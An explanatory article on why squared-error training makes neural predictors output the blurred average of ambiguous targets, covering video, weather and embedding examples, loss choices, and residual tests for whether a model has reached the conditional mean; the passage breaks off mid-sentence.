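# Why squared-error prediction blurs ambiguous targets, and when a task-level loss avoids it

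## When one input has many correct targets

In machine learning, a predictor is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an input and guesses a target. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the guesses are from the true targets, averaged over many examples. When the target is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, the next frame of a video or a vector that represents a sentence, the usual loss is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the guess and the target. Squared error works well when the input determines the target. But when an input has several correct targets, squared error trains the network to predict their average, which is often not a correct target.

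Suppose a ball in a video rolls behind a screen. In the next frame it is equally likely to appear at the screen's left or right edge, and nothing in the video so far shows which. A network has to predict the ball's position, with −1 for the left edge and +1 for the right. If it predicts one of the edges, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2² = 4 the other half, an average of 2. If it predicts 0, the middle of the screen, its squared error is always 1. So 0 is the best answer under squared error, even though the ball never appears there. If the network has to predict the whole frame as pixels, the best answer is a picture with a half-strength ball at each edge.

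In *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction*, Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues (2017) created four-frame videos that almost match this case. The first frame shows a triangle, rectangle or circle of random size and colour in the centre of a plain grey field, and the shape then moves in one of eight random directions. The first frame does not show which direction the shape will take. Given only that frame, a network trained with squared error predicted the average of all the outcomes.

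### Where the ambiguity comes from

A target is one-to-many when several different values are correct for the same input. The ball's future is one example. *Video Prediction Using Score-Based Conditional Density Estimation* (Fiquet and Simoncelli, 2024) gives another, in which two frames show two discs moving towards each other. In the training data the larger disc always passed in front, so the order can normally be predicted from size, but when the discs are the same size, the frames don't show which will pass in front. The least-squares estimate of the next frame was a blurry mixture of both orders. A method that draws samples produced sharp frames, with each disc in front about half the time.

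A future can be unpredictable from the input without being random. *VideoFlow* (2019) separates events that are random in themselves from events whose causes the camera misses, such as something off-screen, a person's intentions, or an object's physical properties. Babaeizadeh and colleagues give the example of a robot arm pushing a toy of unknown weight. A cause missing from the input has the same effect on training as chance, but an engineer can sometimes supply it. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) considers a moving square. One frame is not enough to predict its direction, but two are, if the square holds its course. Ambiguity therefore depends on both the input and the target. With a second camera behind the screen, predicting the ball's motion would be an ordinary regression problem.

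Sometimes an input fits many targets because an earlier step discarded the information that identified the true one. Chen notes in *The conditional-mean barrier* (2026) that many different sharp images shrink to the same small one, so a network that must enlarge the small image faces many correct targets. Engineering has the same problem when a flat slice through a composite material fits many three-dimensional structures. The textbook chapter *Conditional Generative Models* gives the example of colouring a grey photograph, where many colours could have produced the same shade. Suppose a T-shirt comes only in teal and pink, and both give the same grey. A least-squares colouriser then paints the shirt grey, a colour it doesn't come in.

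Language adds another source of ambiguity, because the same content can be worded in many ways. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) includes a children's story that opens with a small daisy and the sentence "The daisy had a name." The model continued with "Her name was Daisy", but "She was called Daisy" or "Everybody called her Daisy" would have meant the same thing. A continuation that names the flower Rosie would change the content, so the ambiguity there is again about what comes next in the story. Real text mixes both kinds of ambiguity, even in the choice of a single word. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) lists "mat", "floor" and "couch" as reasonable next words after "the cat sat on the". The difference matters in practice because a reader who only wants to know the flower's name loses nothing when a model settles on one wording, but can't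 learn the name from a blend of two names.

### Terms and notation

Let x be the input (the video so far) and y the target vector, the list of numbers the model should produce (the ball's position, or every pixel of the next frame). The conditional distribution p(y|x) gives the probabilities of the possible targets given x. For the ball, p(−1|x) = p(+1|x) = ½. A target is one-to-many when p(y|x) spreads over more than one value. The conditional mean, E[y|x], is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. For the ball, it is ½·(−1) + ½·(+1) = 0.

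A point predictor f returns a single vector, ŷ = f(x). A loss function L(ŷ, y) penalizes that vector given the true y. Squared error is L(ŷ, y) = Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², with one term for each number in the vector. Training averages it over all examples, so it is often called mean squared error (MSE).

A model can also output a distribution q(y|x) as an estimate of p(y|x). Its likelihood on an example is the value of q(y|x) at the target that occurred, and the likelihoods of independent examples multiply. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and negating it gives a loss. This negative log-likelihood, −log q(y|x) for each example, is small when the model gave the observed target a high probability. Its average over p(y|x) is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x), summed over the possible y. Cross-entropy is lowest when q equals p. In the ball example, a model that gives each side a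 probability of ½ has a cross-entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms. A model that gives the left a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 when the ball turns up there and 2.30 when it does not, which averages 1.20. Machine-learning papers often use "cross-entropy" for the negative log-likelihood of a discrete outcome, such as a word.

Log loss also reflects differences between small probabilities that squared error nearly ignores. *Supervised Learning Foundations*, a textbook chapter on artificial intelligence, gives the example of an insurer who estimates a risk at one in ten million when it is really one in a million. The two estimates look almost identical under squared error, but an insurer who prices policies on the lower one will face ten times as many claims as expected.

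A system that predicts sentences as vectors also needs an encoder and a decoder. An encoder E is a network that turns an object s into a vector y = E(s), called the object's embedding. A decoder turns a vector ŷ into a probability distribution over outcomes, q(t|ŷ). In SONAR, a multilingual text model, the encoder turns a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder turns such a vector back into text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Large Concept Models* (2024), Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues trained networks to predict the next sentence's SONAR embedding, and squared error was one of the losses they tried.

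The t in q(t|ŷ) is the task outcome, the result users need from the prediction and score it on, such as a sentence, a label or an answer. It need not be y itself. A frame with two pale balls is good enough for software that has to report the ball's colour, because both balls have the right hue, but it is useless for software that has to report the ball's side. A task-level loss, −log q(t|ŷ), trains the predictor on t through a decoder, as Dragunov and colleagues do with SONAR's decoder.

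### The loss determines which summary comes out

A point predictor returns a single vector, so it cannot represent the whole distribution of correct targets. Chen describes its output as a lossy summary of p(y|x) and says the training loss determines which summary it is. In the simplest setting there is no input, only a list of numbers and one guess for all of them. *Supervised Learning Foundations* uses a list of five holidays that lasted 1, 6, 6, 2 and 1 days. The loss determines the best guess for this list in the same way as it does for the ball.

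| Loss | Penalty | What it selects | Ball (left −1, right +1) | Holidays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | squared distance from the truth | mean | 0 | 3.2 |
| Absolute error | distance from the truth | median | anything from −1 to +1 | 2 |
| Zero–one loss | 0 if exactly right, otherwise 1 | most probable value (mode) | −1 or +1 | 1 or 6 |
| Worst case | largest distance that can occur | midpoint of the extremes | 0 | 3.5 |
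| Negative log-likelihood | −log of the probability given to the truth | the whole distribution | ½ on each side | 0.4 on 1, 0.2 on 2, 0.4 on 6 |

Nobody in the list took a three-day or four-day holiday, yet 3.2 days is the best guess under squared error because it is the mean. The mean minimises expected squared error for every distribution with a finite variance, which can be proved by expanding the square. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem for the ball either. When the ball is equally likely to be at the left edge (−1) or the right edge (+1), every position from edge to edge has an average absolute error of exactly 1, so the loss doesn't favour the edges over the empty middle. If the odds shift to 60:40 in favour of the right, the mean moves to 0.2, where the ball never appears, while the median and the mode are both +1.

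The choice of loss can change how forecasters rank. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knows the process behind the price forecasts its true mean each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Squared error gives the sensible order, with 5.07 for the statistician, 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Absolute error puts the pessimist ahead of the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and relative error, which divides each miss by the forecast, puts the optimist first. The statistician's forecasts of the mean are correct, but the median minimizes expected absolute error, and for this price the median is less than half the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median has an absolute error of 0.86, lower than the other three.

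Two entries in the table need care when the target is a vector of continuous numbers, such as an image or an embedding. A guess at a continuous quantity is practically never exactly right, so zero–one loss needs a tolerance c. According to Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the best guess is then the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that holds the most probability. Narrowing the tolerance brings that midpoint closer to the peak, but Gneiting left open whether any single loss could select the peak itself. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that none can, even if every distribution is continuous and has only one peak. Two nearly flat distributions can be almost identical and still have their peaks in different places, so an average score cannot favour the right peak in both. A better loss therefore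 cannot train a point predictor to return "the most probable image".

Squared error on a vector selects the mean of each component, while absolute error selects the median of each component separately, and these medians need not fit together. In the moving-shapes example of Babaeizadeh and colleagues, once the shape has moved far enough that its eight possible positions no longer overlap, any given pixel is background grey in at least seven of the eight futures, so its median is grey. The best frame under absolute error therefore contains only the background.

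### What to settle before changing the loss

When a predictor returns blurred frames or bland vectors, the first question is whether the input has many correct targets. Blur can also come from a network that is too small or was trained too briefly, and the remedy then is a better fit under the same loss. If p(y|x) is spread out, the next question is whether predicting the average harms the intended use. Squared error gives the ball's expected position, which is exactly what some users want, and two pale balls are good enough for a program that needs only the ball's colour. Squared error needs replacing only if the average does harm, and the choice of loss then depends on whether the user needs to see the possible targets themselves or needs only the task outcome.

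## What squared-error training learns, and why it looks blurred

A few lines of algebra show that the mean minimises expected squared error, and they also give the lowest error any predictor can reach.

### Squared error splits into two parts

Fix one input x and write m for the conditional mean, E[y|x]. A prediction f misses the true target by y − f, which is the same as (y − m) + (m − f). With ‖v‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a vector v, squaring the miss gives

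‖y − f‖² = ‖y − m‖² + 2(m − f)·(y − m) + ‖m − f‖².

Now average over all the targets that are possible for x. The last term contains no y, so it stays as it is. In the middle term m − f is a fixed vector, and y − m averages to zero because m is the average of y. The middle term disappears, leaving

E[‖y − f‖² | x] = ‖m − f‖² + E[‖y − m‖² | x].

The first term on the right is the squared distance from the prediction to the conditional mean. The second is the conditional variance, the spread of the possible targets around their mean. The prediction affects only the first term, which is zero exactly when f = m. For the ball that reappears at −1 or +1, the conditional variance is 1. Predicting 0 gives an expected squared error of 0 + 1 = 1, and predicting either edge gives 1 + 1 = 2.

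Chen works out the general case of two equally likely targets, a and b. The mean is halfway between them and the conditional variance is (a − b)²/4, so doubling the gap quadruples the error that no predictor can remove.

The mean minimizes expected squared error whether or not the data are normally distributed, although people sometimes attribute blur to an assumption of normality. The normal distribution matters only to someone who reads the loss as a probability model. Winkler, Worrall and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Likelihoods with Conditional Normalizing Flows*, point out that squared error is the negative log-likelihood of a model in which every pixel has its own normal distribution, independent of the others and with the same fixed spread. Samples from that model are the mean image plus unrelated speckle at each pixel, so people usually display its most probable image instead,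 which is the blurred mean.

### A ball on a six-pixel strip

Suppose a frame is a strip of six pixels, all dark (0) except for a one-pixel ball (1), which is equally likely to be in pixel 2 or pixel 5. The mean strip is (0, ½, 0, 0, ½, 0), with a half-bright ball at each of the two positions.

| Predicted strip | Error if the ball is in pixel 2 | Error if the ball is in pixel 5 | Expected error |
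|---|---|---|---|
| Half-bright balls in pixels 2 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full ball in pixel 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| No ball | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Full ball in pixel 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Predicting a full ball in pixel 2 has twice the expected error of predicting the two ghosts. When the guess is wrong, the error includes both the ball missing from pixel 5 and the extra ball in pixel 2. An empty strip only misses the ball, so its average error is the same as the guess's. With more possible places, the empty strip does better than a guess. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of eight pixels, the mean strip has an expected error of 0.875, the empty strip 1, and a full ball in one of the eight pixels 1.75. Squared error therefore favours a faint prediction over a definite one, and the more places there are, the fainter the best prediction is.

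The result also depends on how the target is encoded. A network that predicts the ball's position as a single number would average 2 and 5 to get 3.5, the middle of the strip, where the ball never goes. Drawing a ball there gives the worst pixel error in the table. With the same uncertainty, a network that predicts pixels also learns a mean, but its mean is an image of two faint balls.

### From ghosts to blur

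Two possible positions give a double image, while many possible positions close together give a smooth blur. For example, the network may be able to predict that a row of pixels changes from dark on the left to bright on the right, but not exactly where the edge is. In the mean image, the brightness of each pixel is the probability that the edge lies to its left. If the edge's position has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the brightness climbs from 10% to 90% over about five pixels, even though the edge is sharp in every possible frame.

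The same holds for any pattern e that shifts as a whole by an unknown distance s. If π(s) is the probability of each shift, the mean image at pixel u is

m(u) = Σₛ π(s) e(u − s).

This averaging convolves the pattern with the distribution of its positions, which is the same calculation a photo editor's blur filter does. When the shifts are normally distributed, the mean is exactly a Gaussian blur of the pattern.

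Blur removes fine detail first. If stripes repeat every λ pixels and their position has Gaussian uncertainty with a standard deviation of σ pixels, the mean over possible positions keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/λ²) of their contrast. With σ = 2, stripes of wavelength 32 keep about 93%, those of wavelength 8 keep 29%, and those of wavelength 4 keep 0.7%. A two-pixel uncertainty therefore barely changes the outline of a large object but removes its fine texture. Where nothing moves, the position is certain and the mean is as sharp as the original, so a predicted video can show blurred figures against a sharp background.

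Weather forecasters have long called the error from a misplaced detail the double penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI weather prediction, gives a formula for it. If a forecast wave of amplitude A is out of step with the real one by an angle φ, the mean squared error is A²(1 − cos φ). Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, which is lower once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. For a convective system with waves 200 km long, a displacement of 50 km is a quarter of a wavelength, and forecasting the system gives twice the error of leaving it out. For a planetary wave about 8,000 km long, the same displacement gives an error of less than a thousandth of A².

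Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, measured this effect in GraphCast, a neural weather model from Google DeepMind. They showed that if a forecast has a correlation ρ with the truth, squared error is lowest when the forecast varies only ρ times as much as the truth. They then split temperature maps into waves of different lengths and tracked those of about 400 km while a coarser version of the model trained. The strength of the predicted waves, relative to the real ones, soon settled close to the correlation between the two. The network first smoothed these waves away, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. In the full model's five-day forecasts, waves of about 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their energy, although the grid points are only about 28 km apart at the equator. Its five-day forecast of Hurricane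 Ian in 2022 put the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak.

### Averaging embeddings

The same arithmetic applies to embeddings. Suppose an input has K equally likely answers whose embeddings have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Their mean is their sum divided by K. Because they are orthogonal, the mean has squared length K · (1/K)² = 1/K and length 1/√K. Four answers give a mean of length 0.5, and a hundred give 0.1. The six-pixel strip is the case K = 2, because its two possible frames are orthogonal vectors of length 1.

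The expected squared error of the mean is 1 − 1/K, compared with 1 for an all-zero vector. With a hundred orthogonal answers, even the best prediction has an error of 0.99. Rescaling the mean to length 1 doesn't recover an answer, because its cosine similarity to each one stays at 1/√K, or 0.1 for a hundred answers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal.

Embeddings of related sentences are rarely orthogonal. If K unit-length answer embeddings have pairwise cosine similarity c, the squared length of their mean is c + (1 − c)/K. Four paraphrases with c = 0.8 have a mean of length 0.92, which points in nearly the same direction as each paraphrase. Averaging distorts different wordings of one thought much less than it distorts different thoughts, provided that the encoder places the wordings close together.

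Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that text often has this problem. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which hide part of an input and train a network to predict the embedding of the hidden part. The pixels around a missing image patch usually constrain it tightly, but a missing word or phrase can have several completions whose embeddings point in distinct directions. The squared-error prediction is then their average, which may match none of them. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) derives the same decomposition for such models and notes that the mean often falls in the empty space between groups of valid targets. An averaged image is visibly wrong, but an averaged embedding is a list of numbers, so nobody notices the problem until they decode or use it.

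Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, measured how far such predictions fall from any valid future. In their synthetic videos, a red square and a blue ball move around a box, and at each wall an object either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with probability ½ each. The models saw 16 frames and predicted embeddings of the next 16, from which a separate pretrained decoder read the objects' coordinates. The researchers could list every possible future, so they measured the distance from each prediction to the nearest one. A network trained by regression to give one answer had an average error of 15.7, while a network of the same design that draws samples had 4.35. The decoder's error on the true embeddings was 1.01. An earlier sampling method had an error of 14.5, hardly better than regression, so sampling alone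 does not guarantee valid futures.

### Why more data, more capacity or added noise does not help

A larger network can bring f closer to m, but it cannot reduce the conditional variance. Chen showed this with data in which each x has two equally likely values of y, one above a wavy curve and one below it. The average conditional variance was 0.295. A degree-9 polynomial, fitted to 800 points by least squares, had a test error of 0.302, and its curve ran between the two branches. Chen tried degrees up to 30, and the test error levelled off near 0.295.

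More data has the same limit, since a training set with ten times as many balls rolling behind screens has ten times as many exits on each side. If anything, more data makes predictions blurrier. A large network with few examples can memorise the one outcome it saw for each input, so its outputs look sharp on the training videos, but this doesn't help with new ones. As similar inputs with different outcomes accumulate, memorising gets harder and the network moves towards the mean. Only extra information in the input, such as a second camera, lowers the conditional variance.

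Subich and colleagues tested whether GraphCast's forecasts were too smooth because it had trained for too short a time. They trained it further with ordinary squared error, and its forecasts stayed too smooth. When they instead used a loss that scores the strength of each wave separately from its position, the finest scale that the forecasts represented realistically fell from 1,250 km to 160 km. The network and training schedule were the same in both cases, so the squared-error loss caused the smoothing.

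Another idea is to give the network a random number z as a second input, so that it can produce a different answer each time. For a predictor g(x, z) with z independent of the target, Chen shows that the expected squared error splits into three parts:

E[(y − g)²] = E[Var(y|x)] + E[(E[y|x] − E_z[g])²] + E[Var_z(g)].

The first part is the conditional variance, as before. The second measures how far the network's average answer is from the conditional mean, and the third is the variance of the network's answers. The last two both add to the loss, so the best network removes the variance in its answers by ignoring z and returning the conditional mean. Chen calls this variance suppression.

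In the ball example, a network that predicts −1 or +1 at random with equal probability reproduces the true distribution exactly, but its squared error averages 2, twice that of always predicting the midpoint, where the ball never goes. In Chen's experiment with the two branches, the average variance of the model's random component fell from 0.64 to 0.0000001 during training, although the true variance was 0.295. Chen notes that averaging several trained networks does not help, because it reduces only the error that comes from limited data.

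The result applies when the loss compares each random output directly with the one target that occurred. Diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step, also train with squared error. But their network learns the average for a single noisy step, and the sampler combines many steps into a sharp image.

### What absolute error changes

Under absolute error, the best prediction for each pixel is its median, which makes the predicted edge sharp even when its position is uncertain. A pixel is bright in the median image if the edge lies to its left in more than half of the possible frames, so the image switches from dark to bright at one point. That point is the median edge position, and the true edge may be elsewhere.

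Small objects can vanish from the median image, as Babaeizadeh and colleagues' moving shapes would. If the position again has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a bright bar must be at least about three pixels wide for any of it to appear.

On the six-pixel strip, every brightness from 0 to 1 in pixels 2 and 5 gives a total expected absolute error of 1, so the two ghosts tie with an empty strip and with a full ball in one place. With three equally likely places, the empty strip has the lowest expected absolute error. *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that the medians of embeddings need not be unique either.

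Training on absolute error also discourages added noise. He and Cheng (2022), in *Revisiting ℓ1 Loss in Super-Resolution*, studied enlarging small images, where minimising absolute error gives the median of the plausible large images instead of their mean. Their network predicted a central value and a noise size for each pixel, and they trained it on the absolute error of the image with that noise added. The noise size shrank towards zero during training. Random variation keeps the expected absolute error at its minimum only if it stays within a range of tied medians, as it does for the coin-tossing ball, and normally distributed noise can always fall outside that range.

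When Subich and colleagues trained GraphCast further with absolute error, its weather forecasts became somewhat sharper at wavelengths between 250 and 1,250 km, but finer detail was still too smooth.

### When a sharper loss also wins on squared error

In an early study of blurred video, *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) found that a network trained with squared error did not have the lowest squared error, although the theorem seems to imply that it should. They trained convolutional networks to predict the next frame of a video from the previous four. The training examples were 32 × 32-pixel patches with visible movement, cut from sports videos. The networks built up each prediction from a coarse 4 × 4 version to the full patch.

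The researchers compared several losses, including a gradient difference loss, which penalises a prediction when the contrasts between neighbouring pixels differ from those in the true frame. They also tested an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell real frames from predicted ones and the predictor learns to fool it. They used 378 clips from UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, and scored only the moving parts of each frame. Their main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀ of the ratio of the squared maximum brightness to the mean squared error. A higher PSNR is better, and a gain of 3 means roughly half the squared error.

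| Method | Extra training on 64 × 64 patches | PSNR, first frame | PSNR, second frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | no | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error | no | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| Gradient difference and absolute error | no | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| Gradient difference and absolute error | yes | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| Adversarial and squared error | yes | 30.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial and gradient difference | yes | 31.5 | 28.0 |
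| Copying the last frame | – | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Moving pixels along their recent paths | – | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The best of these networks scored 31.5 on the first frame. The squared-error network scored 27.6, which corresponds to about two and a half times as much squared error. Part of that gap comes from the extra training on larger patches that the best-scoring networks had, not from the loss. This training added 0.5 on the first frame and 1.5 on the second for the only loss in the table tested both with and without it. Without the extra training, the gap between squared error and the gradient difference loss is still large, at 1.8 on the first frame.

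The row for copying the last frame shows how this can happen. Copying is a function of the four input frames, so the true conditional mean must do at least as well on average over the data it belongs to. The squared-error network did worse than copying, scoring 27.6 against 28.6 in the moving areas and 20.1 against 30.0 over whole frames, so it had clearly not learned the conditional mean of the test videos. One reason is that it was trained on patches chosen for their movement and then tested on videos in which most of the picture is still. The theorem guarantees the lowest squared error only for a predictor that has learned the conditional mean of the data it is scored on. These results are therefore poor evidence about the theorem, though they do show that a different loss can train a better network.

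Mathieu and colleagues also tried feeding random noise to the adversarial network and saw no difference. In their adversarial training, the squared-error term had twenty times the weight of the adversarial term. Chen's result covers squared error alone, but the squared-error term's penalty on variation would also discourage the network from using the noise.

Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, ran a cleaner test, with the same network and the same kind of images for training and testing. The network had to remove noise from camera images and fill in the colours that the sensor does not record. Its squared error on the test images was 0.56 thousandths when trained with squared error and 0.43 thousandths when trained with absolute error. When they continued training each network with the other loss, the squared error fell to 0.39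 thousandths for both, so the first round of squared-error training had stopped well short of what the network could reach. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change makes the loss worse.

Their images also show that squared error does not blur everything. The noisy input still shows where the edges lie, and the squared-error network kept those edges sharp. Its visible fault was blotches in flat areas such as the sky.

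In newer work, too, the trained network may not match the theorem. *FutureWorld* (2026), which predicts the next state of an interactive video, derives the squared-error decomposition and then lists reasons its own predictor may not return the mean. The network has limited capacity, its loss includes absolute-error terms, and in use it receives generated frames that differ from the training videos. The error left after training is therefore the conditional variance plus whatever the network failed to learn, and separating the two requires tests on held-out data.

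## How to tell whether a model has reached the average

When squared error stops falling during training, the network has either reached the conditional mean or got stuck at a higher error, and the loss curve alone does not show which. Chen gives two diagnostics, a test of the residuals and a comparison of the model's R² with the highest value any model could reach.

### Testing the residuals

A residual is the true target minus the prediction, r = y − f(x). Suppose a network that predicts a ball's position leaves mostly positive residuals for large balls and negative ones for small balls. It could then lower its error by correcting for size. At the conditional mean m(x) no such correction is left, because the residuals average to zero for each input separately. So for every function ψ of the input,

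E[(y − m(x)) · ψ(x)] = 0.

Conversely, a predictor whose residuals satisfy this for every function of the input is the conditional mean. Chen calls the functions an engineer tries "probes".

In a made-up case, a held-out set has 800 examples, 200 at each of x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, where x is the only input. At each x, the target takes two values equally often. A straight line fitted by least squares to separate training data predicts 2x. The probe is x², shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

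| x | Targets (100 of each) | Prediction 2x | Residuals | Probe ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 and −2 | −4 | 0 and 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −4 and −2 | −2 | −2 and 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 | −2 and 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 and 6 | 4 | 0 and 2 | +1 |

The test computes two numbers for each probe:

t(ψ) = Σ rᵢψ(xᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ²ψ(xᵢ)²)

e(ψ) = (average of rᵢψ(xᵢ))² / (average of rᵢ²)

The statistic t measures how strong the evidence is that the trend is real. If the model predicts the conditional mean, t is approximately standard normal and falls outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty. The effect size e is the share of the residual variance that a correction along ψ would remove. In the table, rψ averages 1 and r² averages 2, so t = 800/√1600 = 20 and e = 1²/2 = 0.5. The line has therefore not reached the conditional mean, and adding a term in x² would halve its squared error.

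The probe ψ = x gives 0 here. On the training data it would give 0 even if the line were badly wrong, because least squares makes the training residuals orthogonal to every feature in the fit. The same is nearly true of a neural network's last-layer features once training converges, and a network that has memorised its examples has training residuals close to zero. The test therefore needs data not used in training and probes that the model does not already use as features.

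Significance alone is a poor stopping rule because t grows with the square root of the sample size. If a trend has a correlation of 0.01 with the residuals, removing it would cut the error by one part in ten thousand. With 40,000 examples t is about 2, and with a million it is about 10, although the trend is the same size. Chen instead fixes a tolerance for e in advance, 0.01 in both demonstrations, and uses t only to check that a flagged trend is not due to chance. The threshold for t also has to rise with the number of probes. For twenty probes, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance by twenty, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.

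The worse mistake is to miss a trend because no probe tested for it, since an engineer who finds nothing stops improving the model. Chen guards against this by adding probes until no effect size exceeds the tolerance and the residual error has stopped falling. The second condition is needed because twenty uncorrelated probes with an effect size of 0.009 each would all pass, yet together they could remove 18% of the residual variance. A second network can detect such combinations if it learns to predict the residuals from the input. The share of the residual variance it explains on fresh data is error that the original model could still remove.

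### Comparing R² with its ceiling

R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the target's variance that a model explains:

R² = 1 − E[(y − f(x))²] / Var(y).

The conditional mean has the highest possible value,

R²max = 1 − E[Var(y|x)] / Var(y) = Var(m(x)) / Var(y).

In the table, the targets have variance 12, and each lies 1 away from the mean for its x, so the conditional variance is 1 and the ceiling on R² is 11/12, or 0.917. The line's R² is 1 − 2/12 = 0.833. Adding an x² term changes the predictions to −3, −3, 1 and 5. Every residual is then +1 or −1, every probe gives 0, and R² reaches 0.917.

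A low R² therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) describes an extreme case, a chain that jumps at random among 100 states spaced evenly from −1 to 1. A network trained with squared error to predict the next state had a root-mean-square error of 0.579, and one trained with cross-entropy to predict the probability of every state had 0.577, so both had found the conditional mean. Always predicting 0 would give an error of about 0.58, so the highest possible R² here is only a percent or two.

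In practice, nobody knows the ceiling, the highest R² any predictor could reach. A trained model's R² shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes this point about predicting one vector from another, noting that poor predictions show limited predictability only for the predictor used and put no lower bound on what the best one would leave unexplained. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they have reached the ceiling. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports that ten AI weather models share about half of their error variance one day ahead and about 60% five days ahead. Error that no model could remove would produce that pattern, but so could a flaw in the weather records on which all ten trained.

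### What to do with the result

The residual test shows whether the model can still improve. How much error the user can accept determines whether it needs to. Chen uses these two questions to define four regimes.

| | Remaining error is acceptable | Remaining error is too large |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a sizeable trend | Improve the model only if it is cheap to do so | Underfitting: add the flagged feature, enlarge the model, train better or collect more data |
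| No probe finds one | Stop | The model is at the conditional mean: change the loss |

If a squared error of 1.5 is acceptable in the small example, the straight line underfits and the version with x² needs no further work. If the error must be 0.5 or lower, the version with x² is not good enough, but it already predicts the conditional mean, so more work on the network under squared error will not help. The only remaining options are a different loss or a new input that reveals which of the two values will occur.

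Chen first tried the procedure on the two-branch data, where the ceiling on R² is known to be 0.629. On 2,000 fresh points, a degree-2 polynomial clearly underfit, leaving a trend with t of about 34 and an effect size of 0.43. The degree-9 polynomial left no trend with t above 1.3 or an effect size above about 0.001. Its mean squared residual was 0.296, close to the conditional variance of 0.295, and its R² on separate test data was 0.620.

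The harder demonstration uses the Lorenz-96 system, a standard toy model of the atmosphere, where no formula gives the conditional variance. Eight slow variables are arranged in a ring, and each interacts with eight fast ones. The task is to predict the combined push of the fast variables on a slow variable from that variable and its two neighbours, so that a simulation can leave out the fast ones and need less compute. Chen took 300 snapshots, or 2,400 examples, and used 180 snapshots for fitting, 60 for the residual test and 60 for a final check. As the degree of the polynomial rose from 1 to 3, the largest effect size fell from 0.193 to 0.047 to 0.0034. The t statistic, computed from snapshot averages because the eight examples in a snapshot are correlated, fell from 7.96 to 4.84 to 1.43, which is below the threshold of about 3.6. The procedure therefore stopped at degree 3, with an R²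 of 0.743 on the 60 test snapshots, which implies that about 26% of the variance cannot be predicted from these inputs. That estimate is rough, because R² was only 0.684 on the final 60 snapshots, leaving 32% unexplained.

The missing variance affected a long simulation in which the polynomial replaced the fast variables. The variance of each slow variable was 1.000 times the true value, but the energy of the whole ring, half the average of the squared slow variables, had only 4.6% of its true variance. When Chen kept the polynomial and added random noise, with a size learned by negative log-likelihood, the energy's variance rose to 53% of the true value. Using more neighbours or past values as inputs could lower the conditional variance.

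### Estimating the conditional variance directly

The most direct way to find the floor is to observe several targets for the same input. For an input with n repeats y₁, …, yₙ and average ȳ, the estimate is

s² = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1),

averaged over many inputs. With two repeats this is half their squared difference. The ceiling on R² is then 1 − s²/Var(y). It also equals the correlation between two repeats, because all that they share is the conditional mean.

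One pair of repeats gives a very noisy estimate of the variance. For the ball that reappears at −1 or +1, half the squared difference is 0 if both repeats land on the same side and 2 if they don't, while the true variance is 1. Averaging over 100 inputs reduces the standard error to 0.1. Repeats are easy to get from a simulator. The preprint with the 100-state chain also reports 200 runs of one fluid simulation from the same start, with tiny random disturbances at every step. For text, completions sampled from a language model can stand in for repeats.

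Brain researchers repeat a stimulus to estimate how much of a noisy recording any model could predict. *TRIBE* (2025), a network that predicts brain activity during films, used two films that each participant watched twice. If ρ is the correlation between the two viewings, a model's highest possible correlation with their average is √(2/(1 + 1/ρ)). For ρ = 0.25 that is 0.63, which corresponds to an R² of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for a single viewing. The network reached 0.54 of the maximum correlation on average. *TRIBE* equates this with 54% of the explainable variance, but a ratio of correlations has to be squared to give a share of variance, so the share is only about 30%.

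Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, worked out how such estimates go wrong:

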